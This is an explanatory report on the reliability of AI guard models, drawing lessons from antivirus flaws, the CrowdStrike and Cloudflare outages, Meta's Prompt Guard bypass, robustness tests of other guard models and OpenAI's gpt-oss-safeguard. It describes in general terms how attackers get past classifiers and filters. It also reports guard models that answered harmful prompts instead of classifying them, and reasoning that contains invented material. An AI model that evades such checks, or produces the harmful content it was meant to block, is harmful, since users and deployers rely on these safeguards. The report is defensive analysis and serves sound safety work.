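Researchers have continued to find serious flaws in Defender. In 2026, a researcher using the names Nightmare Eclipse and Chaotic Eclipse published a series of working exploits for Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed (zero-days). *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day* (Constantin, 2026) reports on RoguePlanet, a Defender exploit that gave complete control of fully patched computers. The researcher released it hours after Microsoft's monthly update, which contained a record 200 fixes.

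About a week later, Microsoft was still preparing a patch, according to *Microsoft says it's hard at work on a patch* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Microsoft had fixed the 2017 flaw in two days, and because that flaw was not yet public, customers had been much safer while they waited. A patch can also itself create a risk. In July, TechSpot's *Microsoft's patch for a Windows Defender 0-day* (2026) reported that one of Microsoft's repairs to Defender might have opened a new route for attackers.

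In August, Microsoft was working on a fix for another flaw, ShieldBreak, for which an exploit was already public (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Microsoft Confirms ShieldBreak Defender Flaw*). In September, another exploit, ShieldCrash, worked on computers with that month's patches (Arghire, 2026, *New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender*). Less than two weeks later, Nightmare Eclipse released another. By then, the researcher had come forward as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of Microsoft Germany, according to Kovacs (2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*).

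Exploits that raise privileges typically help an attacker who can already run a program on the computer, so they are less alarming than the flaws of 2016 and 2017, which an attacker could exploit with only a file from outside. The publication of an exploit also does not prove that criminals have used it.

Attackers can also misuse features that work as intended. Microsoft Defender lets a computer's owner exclude files or folders from scanning, which is useful when the scanner keeps raising false alarms. *Hackers Abuse Microsoft Defender Exclusions to Hide Malware* (Ticong, 2026) reported in October that attackers were using this setting to hide their malware. Attackers could misuse a guardrail in the same way if it lets its owner exempt trusted users or sources from checks.

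### Whether antivirus is worth the risk

The obvious reply to Ormandy is that antivirus software prevents more harm than it causes. Symantec evidently agreed, since the advisory that listed the flaws in its scanners also told customers to keep running anti-malware software together with a firewall. Shannon and Moore, too, called buying such protection the "gold-standard" for ordinary users, even though the Witty worm had just harmed some of them because they had bought it.

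The evidence for this reply is mostly indirect. Witty did real damage, but the companies concerned reported no attacks through the flaws that Ormandy found in 2012, 2016 and 2017. In 2018 Microsoft said it had still seen no attacks in the wild aimed at Defender (quoted in Simek, 2018, *Windows Defender Can Now Run in a Sandbox*). Meanwhile, ordinary malware was infecting millions of computers, as Blaster and Storm had done earlier.

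This is reasonable evidence that attackers seldom used these flaws on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about careful attacks on a few targets, because an attacker who controls a scanner is well placed to hide. It also leaves out the other half of the comparison, which is how many infections antivirus software prevents.

Suppose a company with 1,000 computers would have 50 infections a year without antivirus software and 10 with it, but the software also brings a 1% chance each year that an attacker takes over all 1,000 machines. With the software, the company would average about 20 compromised computers a year, still well below 50. The software would do more harm than good on average only if the yearly chance of a complete takeover exceeded about 4%.

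The timing of losses matters as well as the average. Losing 1,000 computers at once may be far worse for the company than losing 50 a year for 20 years, because it can keep working through scattered infections. An intelligence agency or a bank also has to expect capable attackers who will look for a flaw in any software it runs. Ormandy's advice to avoid Sophos was meant for networks like these, and antivirus software may still be a good choice for most people.

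### Cylance and its shared model

The closest antivirus parallel to a guard model is a product from Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry. It used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless, and its customers shared the same model. In July 2019, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber showed that simple changes to most known malicious files could make the product classify them as harmless (CERT Coordination Center, 2019).

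BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed that there was a problem. Three days after Skylight's report came out, it said it had fixed the scoring done on its own servers. Customers would also need a new version of the software on their machines. But the company rejected Skylight's claim of a universal bypass, and said the technique got past one of several anti-malware components in certain circumstances.

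The two companies' dispute was also about disclosure. Skylight had published on 18 July without warning Cylance. Loeb (2019) criticised this as a departure from normal practice in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. Integris, an IT services company, also thought this put users at risk, and asked Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, to explain. Ashkenazy answered that Skylight would have reported a software vulnerability but considered this a "passive bypass".

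The distinction has some basis, since Cylance's code was presumably doing what its programmers intended and the model had learned something wrong. But it makes little difference to a customer whose scanner lets malware through. The CERT Coordination Center treated the problem as a vulnerability, as did the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019).

Whether a systematic miss counts as a vulnerability matters for guard models too. If it does not, a researcher may feel free to publish it without warning, and the firms that use the model may never get a notice to update. A miss is also harder to fix than a parsing mistake. A programmer can add the missing check to a parser and test it, but retraining a model to catch one kind of altered file may leave it open to another.

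### What carries over to guard models

Guard models have some of the features that made antivirus software an attractive target, but usually not the most dangerous one.

| | Antivirus scanner | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| What attackers can send it | Files in many formats | Mostly text, sometimes images |
| How one flaw reaches many users | The maker builds one engine into many products | Many firms download the same model |
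| Privileges it needs | Usually very high | Usually just enough to read an input and return a label |
| Result of a wrong verdict | Malware stays on the computer | Harmful text reaches the main model or the user |
| Result of a takeover | Often control of the whole computer | Control of the program that runs the model, and use of any credentials it holds |

The difference in privileges matters most. A hostile text that fools a guard model produces a wrong label, which can't by itself delete files or install programs. It may still do serious harm if a product relies on it to approve a payment, but that harm comes from how the product uses the label.

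Guard models should also be easier to sandbox than antivirus scanners. Defender's engineers had to separate the parsing code from a program that still needed wide access to the computer. A guard model can often run from the start in a process that receives text, returns a score and has no access to anything else. Sandboxing should add little delay, because running the model probably takes much longer than passing a short message between processes.

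Firms can lose this advantage by running the tools that load guard models with full rights over the server. These tools have had published flaws, and an attacker who exploits one gets the same rights. Even without full rights, an attacker would find the access token in Red Hat's example set-up useful.

A guardrail may also face the same parsing problem as antivirus software. A guard model that checks chat messages receives plain text, but a product that lets users upload PDFs, spreadsheets or compressed archives has to extract the text first. The extraction code must open hostile files in many formats, and it needs a sandbox for the same reasons Defender's parsing code does.

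## The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages

Shared security software can also fail on a large scale without being attacked. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. On 18 November 2025, a faulty data file stopped much of the traffic through Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors to deliver pages and block attacks. Both companies published detailed accounts of their mistakes.

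### How an update crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, where it can see activity across the whole system. CrowdStrike occasionally releases a new version of the sensor, and between releases it sends out small data files with rules for recognising new attack techniques.

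CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a February 2024 version of the sensor, which introduced a new type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm at first because every rule had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never looked for the missing one.

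On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules of this type, and one of them set a real condition on field 21. The next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and ran past the end of the list into invalid memory. An ordinary program that does this usually crashes alone, but this error crashed Windows because it happened in the kernel.

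Several checks could have caught the problem. CrowdStrike's automated tests had 12 cases, all with a wildcard in field 21. A stress test used a rule that matched any value. The program that validated each new file expected the sensor to supply 21 values, so it approved the file. At the time, CrowdStrike did not try every new rule on a real sensor, because the first rule of that type had passed its tests. Microsoft's certification programme also missed the problem, because it tests each version of the sensor with the data files that exist at that point. More tests of the same kind would have achieved little, because they would have relied on the same assumptions.

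The file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Mac and Linux computers were unaffected. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. The outage grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and disrupted banks, hospitals and shops, Fortune (2024) reported.

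Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's fix was to start each machine in Windows' safe mode and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google*. By 29 July, about 99% of the sensors were back online. Attackers can sometimes exploit memory errors, but CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concluded that they could not have used this one to run their own code or gain privileges.

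### How a bot filter stopped web traffic

About 20% of all websites use Cloudflare, according to Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025). The part of Cloudflare that failed in November 2025 resembles an AI guardrail more closely than an antivirus scanner does. It is a trained model that scores every request on whether it comes from a person or an automated program (a bot), and website owners can block requests based on the score.

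The model needs a file listing the traits, or features, that it uses to make its prediction. To keep up with new bots, Cloudflare generated this file every five minutes and sent it to all its machines. In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) explained that at 11:05 UTC engineers had changed the permissions on the database used to build the file. The query that built the file did not specify which part of the database to search, so with the new permissions it also found a second copy of the same entries and added them to the file.

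The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had a limit of 200 because it reserved memory in advance. The faulty file exceeded the limit. The code could not handle that error, so the program that routed traffic stopped, and visitors saw an error page. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) found through outside monitoring that a significant percentage of the monitored Cloudflare-dependent services were returning errors within minutes.

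Cloudflare took about three hours to restore most traffic. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so each run could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, went down by coincidence. They stopped the automatic updates and sent out an older file. During the outage, many customers could not log in to change their Cloudflare settings because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had also failed.

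An older version of the routing software, used by some customers, kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as bot traffic. Websites with rules against bots therefore blocked large numbers of real visitors, while those that didn't use the scores were unaffected. The scores came from a trained filter, and no error message showed that they were wrong.

Some customers may have created new risks by improvising ways around Cloudflare. Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for them, including who had approved emergency routing changes, whether temporary services had become permanent, and what the planned fallback would be next time.

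### Staged release and other repairs

Before the outages, both companies released program code gradually. Cloudflare tried new code on its own employees' traffic, then on customers with free plans, then on growing shares of the rest, and could reverse a release automatically if errors rose. CrowdStrike released its sensor in stages and let customers choose which version to run. But both sent data files to everyone at once, presumably because they considered data safer than code and wanted to respond to attackers quickly.

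After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing data files in stages too. A new rule now goes to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, with a wait at each stage to check for crashes or a jump in false alarms. Customers can decide when and where they receive the files. CrowdStrike also made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, added tests with a real condition in every field, and began testing every new rule. It hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code.

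Cloudflare had not finished its repairs from the first outage when it had another on 5 December, 17 days later. This one lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28% of its web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) explained that engineers were protecting customers against a newly published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. They were rolling out the main change gradually, but they also switched off an internal testing tool that seemed irrelevant to customers, using a system that changed every server within seconds. Switching off the tool exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years.

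Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks later, identified instant worldwide configuration changes as the main feature the two outages shared. In May 2026, Cloudflare announced in a second *Code Orange* post that it had completed the work. Most of its own configuration changes now go out gradually, with monitoring and automatic reversal. If a new bot file is unreadable, the machines keep using the old one. Cloudflare also built emergency access routes for 18 key services, because its security tools had delayed the engineers trying to fix the outages.

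### Security products outside the kernel

Better release practices make a faulty update less likely to spread, but a security product in the kernel can still crash every computer that receives one. Microsoft has worked on both problems. It met security companies in September 2024 and described gradual deployment as a core principle in *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024). SecurityWeek reported that by June 2025, companies in Microsoft's antivirus partnership programme had to release updates in stages and monitor the results. Microsoft also developed a way to remotely repair computers that can't start.

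The larger change is a platform that lets security products do more of their work outside the kernel. It became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next*. Windows sends the security product information about activity in files, running programs and system settings. The product runs like an ordinary application and can block activity through Windows. If the product breaks, Windows should keep running.

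Security vendors have barely started adopting the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to offer their first compatible products by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike planned to follow in early 2027. Microsoft Defender was due to have only a preview version by then. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu described the platform as a way to "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, so Falcon will apparently keep some code in the kernel. The platform is also another component that competing security products would share, so a serious flaw in it could affect all of them.

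### What to do when the filter breaks

A computer that keeps running after its security product crashes is less protected until the product restarts. Designers of AI guardrails similarly have to choose whether a system keeps running without a failed guardrail (failing open) or stops until the guardrail is working again (failing closed).

Cloudflare concluded that its bot filter should have failed open. For most websites, a few hours of extra bots are better than no visitors. But the November outage also affected Cloudflare Access, which checks whether people may log in to a company's internal applications. When those checks failed, users got an error page instead of the application, which was inconvenient, but letting strangers in would have been much worse.

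The choice for an AI product depends on similar factors. Suppose a chat product sends all its requests through one hosted guardrail, which goes down for three hours. During the outage, the product receives 12,500 requests, 125 (1%) of them harmful. The main model refuses 60% of the harmful requests that reach it and answers the rest. When the guardrail is working, it misses 4% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones. The company could also keep a small backup filter on its own servers, which misses 40% of harmful requests and blocks 4% of harmless ones.

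| What happens during the three hours | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail works normally | 124 | 2 |
| It breaks and the product fails closed | 12,375 | 0 |
| It breaks and the product fails open | 0 | 50 |
| It breaks and the backup filter takes over | 495 | 20 |

Failing closed is better than failing open only if one harmful answer is worse than about 250 blocked customers. That might be true of a product that gives medical advice to children, but probably not of one that suggests recipes. The backup is mediocre, but compared with failing open it prevents 30 harmful answers and blocks about 17 customers for each one prevented. The table is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the main model refuses the same share of harmful requests whichever filter they got past.

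It also assumes that users behave as usual. If people learn that the filter is down, some may send requests they expected it to block. If harmful requests rose tenfold, failing open would produce 500 harmful answers, and failing closed would be worthwhile if one harmful answer were worse than blocking about 25 customers. An attacker who knows a product fails open also has a reason to make the filter fail.

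A product can make this choice separately for each thing it does. While its guardrail is down, the travel assistant could keep answering questions about Lisbon but refuse to make payments. Cloudflare now decides case by case, and only when it has no earlier working configuration to fall back on. A customer of a hosted guardrail can't fall back on an earlier version if the service is unreachable, because that version is on the provider's servers too.

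Neither setting helps if the guardrail returns a wrong verdict that looks valid. The websites' rules treated the zeros from Cloudflare's older software as ordinary scores, and because zero meant a bot, they blocked real people. If a guard model such as Shieldstral returned zero every time it was asked whether a text is harmful, every text would count as safe and get through. Users would have little reason to complain, so a company would need to watch for a sudden fall in the share of requests blocked.

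### Market share or release practice

The number of victims in outages like these depends on how many customers a company has and how many of them receive the faulty update before somebody stops it. The first depends largely on market share, and the second on how the company releases updates.

Market share can't explain much of the CrowdStrike outage. Falcon crashed less than 1% of Windows computers, far below the 50% limit that Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems. Microsoft attributed the breadth of the harm to CrowdStrike's popularity with enterprises that run critical services. A limit based on the total number of computers would have missed this problem. The relevant measure of concentration would be the share of airlines or hospitals that depend on one product.

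Staged release would have made a much bigger difference. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the same computers first, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. The fault was easy to notice because computers crashed soon after receiving the file. Dividing the same computers equally among ten companies as careless as CrowdStrike would have cut the worst day to 850,000 crashes but left the average harm unchanged, as with the 100 firms and their filters, while staged release would have reduced both.

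Cloudflare's market share mattered more. The same mistake at a company serving 1% of websites would have affected about a twentieth as many. Even so, releasing the change to 1% of Cloudflare's sites first would have limited the damage to about 0.2% of all websites, and Cloudflare could introduce staged releases within months. Persuading most of its customers to switch would have taken far longer and required a better provider for them to switch to.

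The two versions of Cloudflare's routing software provide a small test of diversity. In December, only the older version failed, and only for customers with a particular set of rules. The newer version, written in a different programming language, did not have the bug. In November, both versions failed, though in different ways, because both read the same faulty file. Using different programs can therefore protect against a bug in one of them, but not against bad data that they share. The December outage also complicates the case for diversity, because it would have been safest that day for every customer to use the newer version.

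Staged release leaves the last customers to receive an update unprotected for longer. All three faulty changes came from efforts to keep up with attackers. Cloudflare now considers near-instant changes useful in many cases but rarely necessary. The delay can also limit the damage from a malicious update if somebody notices it in time.

For AI guardrails, staged release should work well against breakdowns and sudden increases in false alarms, but much less well against misses. If a new version of a guard model stops recognising one kind of harmful text, nothing crashes and few users complain, so the update may appear to work at every stage. To catch misses, the provider would have to test each version on harmful examples before releasing it, and would still find only the kinds it had thought to test for.

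Firms that download a guard model install new versions at different times, which creates a rough, unplanned form of staged release. Customers of a hosted guardrail may all receive each change at the same time, so they depend on the provider's release practices as well as the quality of its filter.

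## Meta's Prompt Guard after its weakness became public

Prompt Guard is a free guard model from Meta that detects prompt attacks, which are inputs that try to make an AI model disregard its developer's instructions or its safety training. A researcher published a weakness in the first version in July 2024, and Meta released a replacement nine months later. In September 2026, requests for the first version still exceeded four million a month.

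### A filter with a warning attached

Prompt Guard checks an input before a larger model reads it. It is tiny for a language model, with 86 million parameters plus 192 million for its vocabulary, so a company can run or retrain it without specialised hardware.

The first version sorted text into three classes. "Jailbreak" meant an explicit attempt to override the main model's instructions, "injection" meant instructions that seemed out of place, such as a line in a web page telling an assistant to recommend one product over its rivals, and "benign" meant everything else. Meta suggested checking web pages and other outside material for both jailbreaks and injections, but checking users' messages only for jailbreaks, to give users some freedom in how they talk to a product.

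In the model card *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), Meta warned that attackers could use the open model to craft inputs that fool it. Meta still thought the filter was usually worth deploying, for two reasons. Less motivated attackers tend to use well-known techniques, which the filter catches easily. A successful attack also has to get past both the filter and the main model, and Meta had found that elaborate prompts capable of beating a main model's safety training were often easier for the filter to spot.

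On 29 July 2024, days after Prompt Guard's release, Aman Priyanshu of the security company Robust Intelligence described a simple weakness that made it miss almost any attack. SC Media reported that Meta had acknowledged the weakness and was working on a fix. The OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classed the discovery as a hazard because nobody had reported any actual harm.

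The discovery undermined Meta's first reason, since an attacker with little motivation can copy someone else's trick. The second reason depends on whether the main model can still interpret an input that gets past the filter. If it can, the attacker only has to defeat the main model.

### What version 2 improved

Prompt Guard 2 came out on 29 April 2025, according to Hugging Face (2025), the website where Meta and other developers publish open models. It has a version with 86 million parameters and a smaller, faster one with 22 million. Meta changed how the model prepares text, to make it harder to manipulate, but published no figure in the model card for how well this works. Meta also changed the training to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text.

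Meta's card for version 2, on the same page as the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), compares the models on a private test of English jailbreaks, using datasets that Meta had kept out of the training. The comparison fixes the false alarm rate at 1%. If the same rates held for 10,000 inputs containing 100 attacks, the results would be:

| Model | Share of attacks caught | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs blocked |
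|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 21.2% | 21 | 79 | 99 |
| Version 2, 22M | 88.7% | 89 | 11 | 99 |
| Version 2, 86M | 97.5% | 97 or 98 | 2 or 3 | 99 |

Fewer than one in five of the inputs blocked by version 1 would be attacks, compared with about half for the larger version 2.

Meta had reported much better results in version 1's own model card. The model caught 97.5% of jailbreaks from outside its training data, but with a false alarm rate of 3.9%. At that rate, the filter would block 386 of the 9,900 harmless inputs in the example. On texts from the same datasets as its training data, version 1 caught at least 99.5% of attacks with a false alarm rate below 1%, but a new customer's inputs would rarely resemble that data so closely. Detection also varied with the type of attack. On a test of instructions hidden in documents, version 1 caught 71.4% at a 1% false alarm rate, more than three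 times the share it caught in Meta's later test.

Version 1 could do well at a 3.9% false-positive rate and badly at 1% because a small group of harmless texts got very high scores. In Meta's private test, a random attack scored higher than a random harmless text 98.7% of the time. But slightly more than 1% of the harmless texts apparently scored higher than most of the attacks, so a threshold high enough to let most of those texts through also let most of the attacks through.

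Meta's figures also imply that version 1 caught roughly 87% or more of attacks in the same test at a false alarm rate of 5%. The 98.7% is the area under the curve on a graph of the share of attacks caught against the false alarm rate, so 1.3% of the total area lies above the curve. Between false alarm rates of 0% and 1%, the model missed at least 78.8% of attacks, which accounts for about 0.8 points of that area and leaves about 0.5 points for all the higher rates. If the model had still missed more than about 13% of attacks at 5%, it would have missed at least that share at every rate from 1% to 5%, and those four points alone would have accounted for more than the remaining area. A 5% false alarm rate might be good enough for a small internal tool but would annoy a lot of people on a busy public service.

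Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high for a large service, where most traffic is harmless. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared detectors at a rate of 0.1%, and version 1 of Prompt Guard caught 9.4% of the attacks in the paper's benchmark. The benchmark was somewhat unfair to Prompt Guard because it counted everything users typed directly as harmless, while Meta had designed the model to flag jailbreaks among those messages.

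The gap between the versions was much smaller in Meta's other comparison, which used AgentDojo, a test environment where AI agents carry out tasks while facing prompt attacks. With the filters set to reduce the agents' usefulness by 3%, version 1 prevented 67.6% of attacks and the larger version 2 prevented 81.2%. Three competing filters prevented between 12.9% and 22.2%.

### Downloads of the old version

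Meta tells developers to migrate to the new version on its page *Llama Prompt Guard 2*. But a September 2026 copy of version 1's Hugging Face page, *Prompt-Guard-86M*, listed 4,494,080 downloads. This number covers only the previous 30 days, as a reply in the forum thread *Model download statistics* explains.

Version 1 had far fewer monthly downloads in early 2025, before version 2 existed. A copy of MittyN's *Prompt Guard* (2024), one user's list of models on the site, showed 19,100 in February. Another user's list, Ruaneyr's *tst* (2024), showed 31,000 in March. Monthly downloads grew about 145-fold in the year and a half in which Meta replaced version 1.

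The 22M version 2 had 7,722 monthly downloads in May 2026. This is weak evidence of how many users moved from version 1, because the natural replacement is the 86M model, which is the same size as version 1 and also handles languages other than English. The 86M model's download count would be much better evidence.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Hugging Face usually counts every request for a model's small configuration file, according to its *Models Download Stats*. A program that requests the file each time it starts can therefore add many downloads, as can an automated system that rebuilds and tests a product after every code change. Version 1's total averages about 104 requests a minute, nearly all of which could come from one large company starting new copies of its product 100 times a minute. The rise since March 2025 is probably due more to a few automated systems than to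 145 times as many users.

The count can also be too low, because a firm might download the model once and copy it to 1,000 servers, or get it from another site. Microsoft's Azure catalogue still listed version 1 in June 2026. It labelled the entry "Version: 2", although the text below was Meta's card for the first model.

The downloads show that some systems were still requesting version 1 by name 16 months after its replacement came out, but not how many products rely on it, what they use it for, or whether another filter backs it up.

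### Why old copies stay in use

Antivirus software fetches its own updates, but a downloaded guard model is mainly a file of numbers and can't check for a new version. The code of the product using the model determines which file to load, and that code changes only when a developer edits it.

A system that downloads Prompt-Guard-86M again still gets version 1, because Meta published version 2 as separate models with new names.

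Meta could have released the new parameters under the old name. Many automated systems would then have switched the next time they started, perhaps within a day. But this would have been a sudden worldwide change, like those that caused trouble for CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, and some products would probably have broken because version 1 returns three labels and version 2 returns two. Firms that kept their own copy of the file would not have received the change.

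Some products need more work to adopt version 2 than Meta's term "drop-in replacement" suggests. Meta removed the "injection" label because it had found the category too broad to be useful. Version 2 flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. A shopping assistant that used the old label to catch web pages with hidden product recommendations would need new code, and might need another filter to catch those pages. Developers also have to accept a new licence, and they should choose a new threshold because the two models score texts differently.

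The old version of Prompt Guard keeps running. It doesn't crash when it misses an attack, and the developer who installed it may have left the company or never seen Meta's advice to migrate.

Shared software can make the move easier. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *prompt guard* lists only the two version 2 models as supported, so developers who choose Prompt Guard through its library get a current model even if they don't know about the old weakness. Relying on an intermediary has this advantage only if the intermediary keeps its list up to date.

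### Similar weaknesses in other guard models

Switching to another maker's guard model would not necessarily have solved the problem. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 13 guard models, not including Prompt Guard, and two versions of a general model from Mistral AI. The tests started with 100 clearly unsafe prompts, then made small changes that left the prompts understandable to most main models.

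The changes often misled the filters. Llama Guard 3 8B missed one of the original prompts, but it missed 20 when the researchers applied one simple kind of change, using the most effective version for each prompt. By February 2025, this model accounted for 56% of Hugging Face downloads of the 13 guard models, and Meta's Llama Guard series as a whole accounted for 87%. Bassani and Sanchez concluded that several deployed systems probably rely on it. They withheld their test materials until developers had largely dealt with the problems.

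IBM's four Granite Guardian models seemed to do much better under the same test, missing at most five of the 100 prompts. But the same kind of change also made them flag more harmless prompts, between 7 and 62 of 100 depending on the model and the change, up from at most three when the text was normal. They had apparently learned to treat odd-looking text as unsafe. A company with many customers who type carelessly, or in a second language, would therefore get more false alarms.

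The researchers also tried attacks that an algorithm had optimised against a model, a danger Meta had mentioned in Prompt Guard's first model card. Even the smallest attacks fooled the 15 models 44.5% of the time on average. The test used only 100 prompts, all in English and all very unsafe, so it is better at exposing weaknesses than at proving that a model is robust.

Guard models can also fail on unfamiliar requests without such tampering. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The most accurate model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. A Granite Guardian model had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points, but it judged only 56.2% of the public prompts correctly.

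Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a filter that let everything through would have scored 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Llama Guard 3 8B's score fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but if it passed all ten harmless new prompts, Young's totals imply that it caught few of the harmful prompts in either set, about 22% of the public ones and 19% of the new ones. On the same assumption, the share of harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard-8B caught fell much more, from about 91% to about 29%.

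Young suspected that some models had seen the public prompts in training, but could not prove it. The new prompts may also have been harder, because Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to succeed. With so few new prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's fall.

In more than 10% of their responses, two of the models also answered the prompt instead of classifying it, sometimes producing the harmful content they were supposed to block. Prompt Guard can't do this because it can only output labels.

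### Retraining a private copy

Meta recommends retraining both versions of Prompt Guard on a company's own data. This could make the filter better at judging the company's normal traffic and leave attackers without an exact copy to practise on.

The evidence for the first benefit is good. Version 1's near-perfect results on familiar data suggest that a small model can do very well when its training matches its job. Jacob and colleagues trained their own detector on one part of their benchmark and tested it on another. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 65.3% of attacks, while version 1 caught 9.4%, although both larger models and better data contributed to their results.

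The faults that retraining has to fix depend on the company's subject matter. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes a small detector, trained on general text, that caught only 43.5% of attacks phrased in programming vocabulary. On legal texts it caught nearly all the attacks but blocked more legitimate questions. A software company would therefore need to retrain it to catch more attacks, while a law firm would need it to block fewer legitimate questions. Retraining for one might do little for the other.

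Companies can easily overestimate the improvement, though. The benchmark in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) combines 17 datasets, of which six contain only malicious texts and five only harmless ones. A model trained on such data can learn to recognise the style of a dataset instead of the signs of an attack. It will then do well on new examples from the same datasets and badly on anything else. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary tests overstate detectors' quality for this reason. A fairer test leaves a whole dataset out of training and uses it only for evaluation. A company could likewise test its detector on attacks from a source it hasn't trained on.

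The security benefit is less certain. Retrained copies of Prompt Guard all start from the same public parameters, unlike the image classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained separately, and may still miss many of the same attacks after a short round of extra training. The attacker in the earlier example of 100 firms needed more than 50 victims to make a profit, so the attack would still be profitable if it worked on more than half of the retrained copies.

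Companies can also train guard models specifically to resist attacks. *Gamma-Guard* (2025) adds small parts to an existing guard model and trains them to resist manipulated inputs. The model's accuracy on attacks rose from below 5% to 95%, while its accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by eight percentage points. However, an adaptive attacker would look for attacks that weren't in the test, and few companies could accept losing eight points on normal traffic.

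A variant also has to stay secret. Some developers publish theirs, as Euanyu did with *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, a copy of version 2 retrained to find attacks in documents that an assistant retrieves. Other developers can then use the variant, but attackers can study it as easily as the original. Even if a company keeps its variant private, an attacker may learn a lot by sending messages to the product and seeing which ones it blocks, though the company can watch for such attempts and limit them.

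Retraining Prompt Guard is therefore mainly worth doing for better accuracy on a company's own traffic, with any extra security secondary. Retraining also makes later migration harder, because the changes don't transfer to a new version. A company that retrained version 1 in 2024 has to repeat the training and testing on version 2 or keep using a private copy that may still have the weakness Priyanshu reported.

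## OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the case for shared safety tools

A company that wants a guard model to enforce its own rules usually has to retrain it, then repeat the work when a new version comes out. With gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, the company writes its rules in ordinary language and the model applies them. Thousands of companies could share this free model while each enforces its own policy. If that works, they would get the savings of a shared defence, such as splitting the cost of finding flaws, with less of the risk of a monoculture.

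### How the model applies a policy

The model takes a policy and a text to judge under it. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict, and the deployer decides what to do with the verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the examples of a gaming forum looking for posts about cheating and a review site looking for fake reviews.

Developers train most guard models on thousands of texts that they have labelled according to a policy, but don't give the models the policy itself. A deployer of gpt-oss-safeguard can change the policy without retraining the model. The deployer can also read the model's reasoning when a verdict looks wrong, although OpenAI warns that the reasoning sometimes contains invented material that doesn't match the policy.

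gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, both with open weights. The models use the same approach as Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it when its verdicts matched those of human experts. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant texts, and Safety Reasoner reviews only those. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches.

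### OpenAI's own results

In OpenAI's main test, the model judged each text under several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger version got 46.3% of texts right and the smaller one 43.6%, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The general models OpenAI built them on scored about 32%, so the extra training helped. Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI has not released, scored 52.2%.

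These scores are better than they sound, because a model that was right 85% of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right for only 44% of texts.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every text takes a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI also tested the models as chatbots, a use it advises against. In one test, a user tried to make the model say a phrase that its instructions prohibited. The smaller version resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the general model it came from. The lower resistance might matter for filtering, because a hostile text can contain instructions aimed at the filter, but the test did not measure that directly.

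### Outside tests

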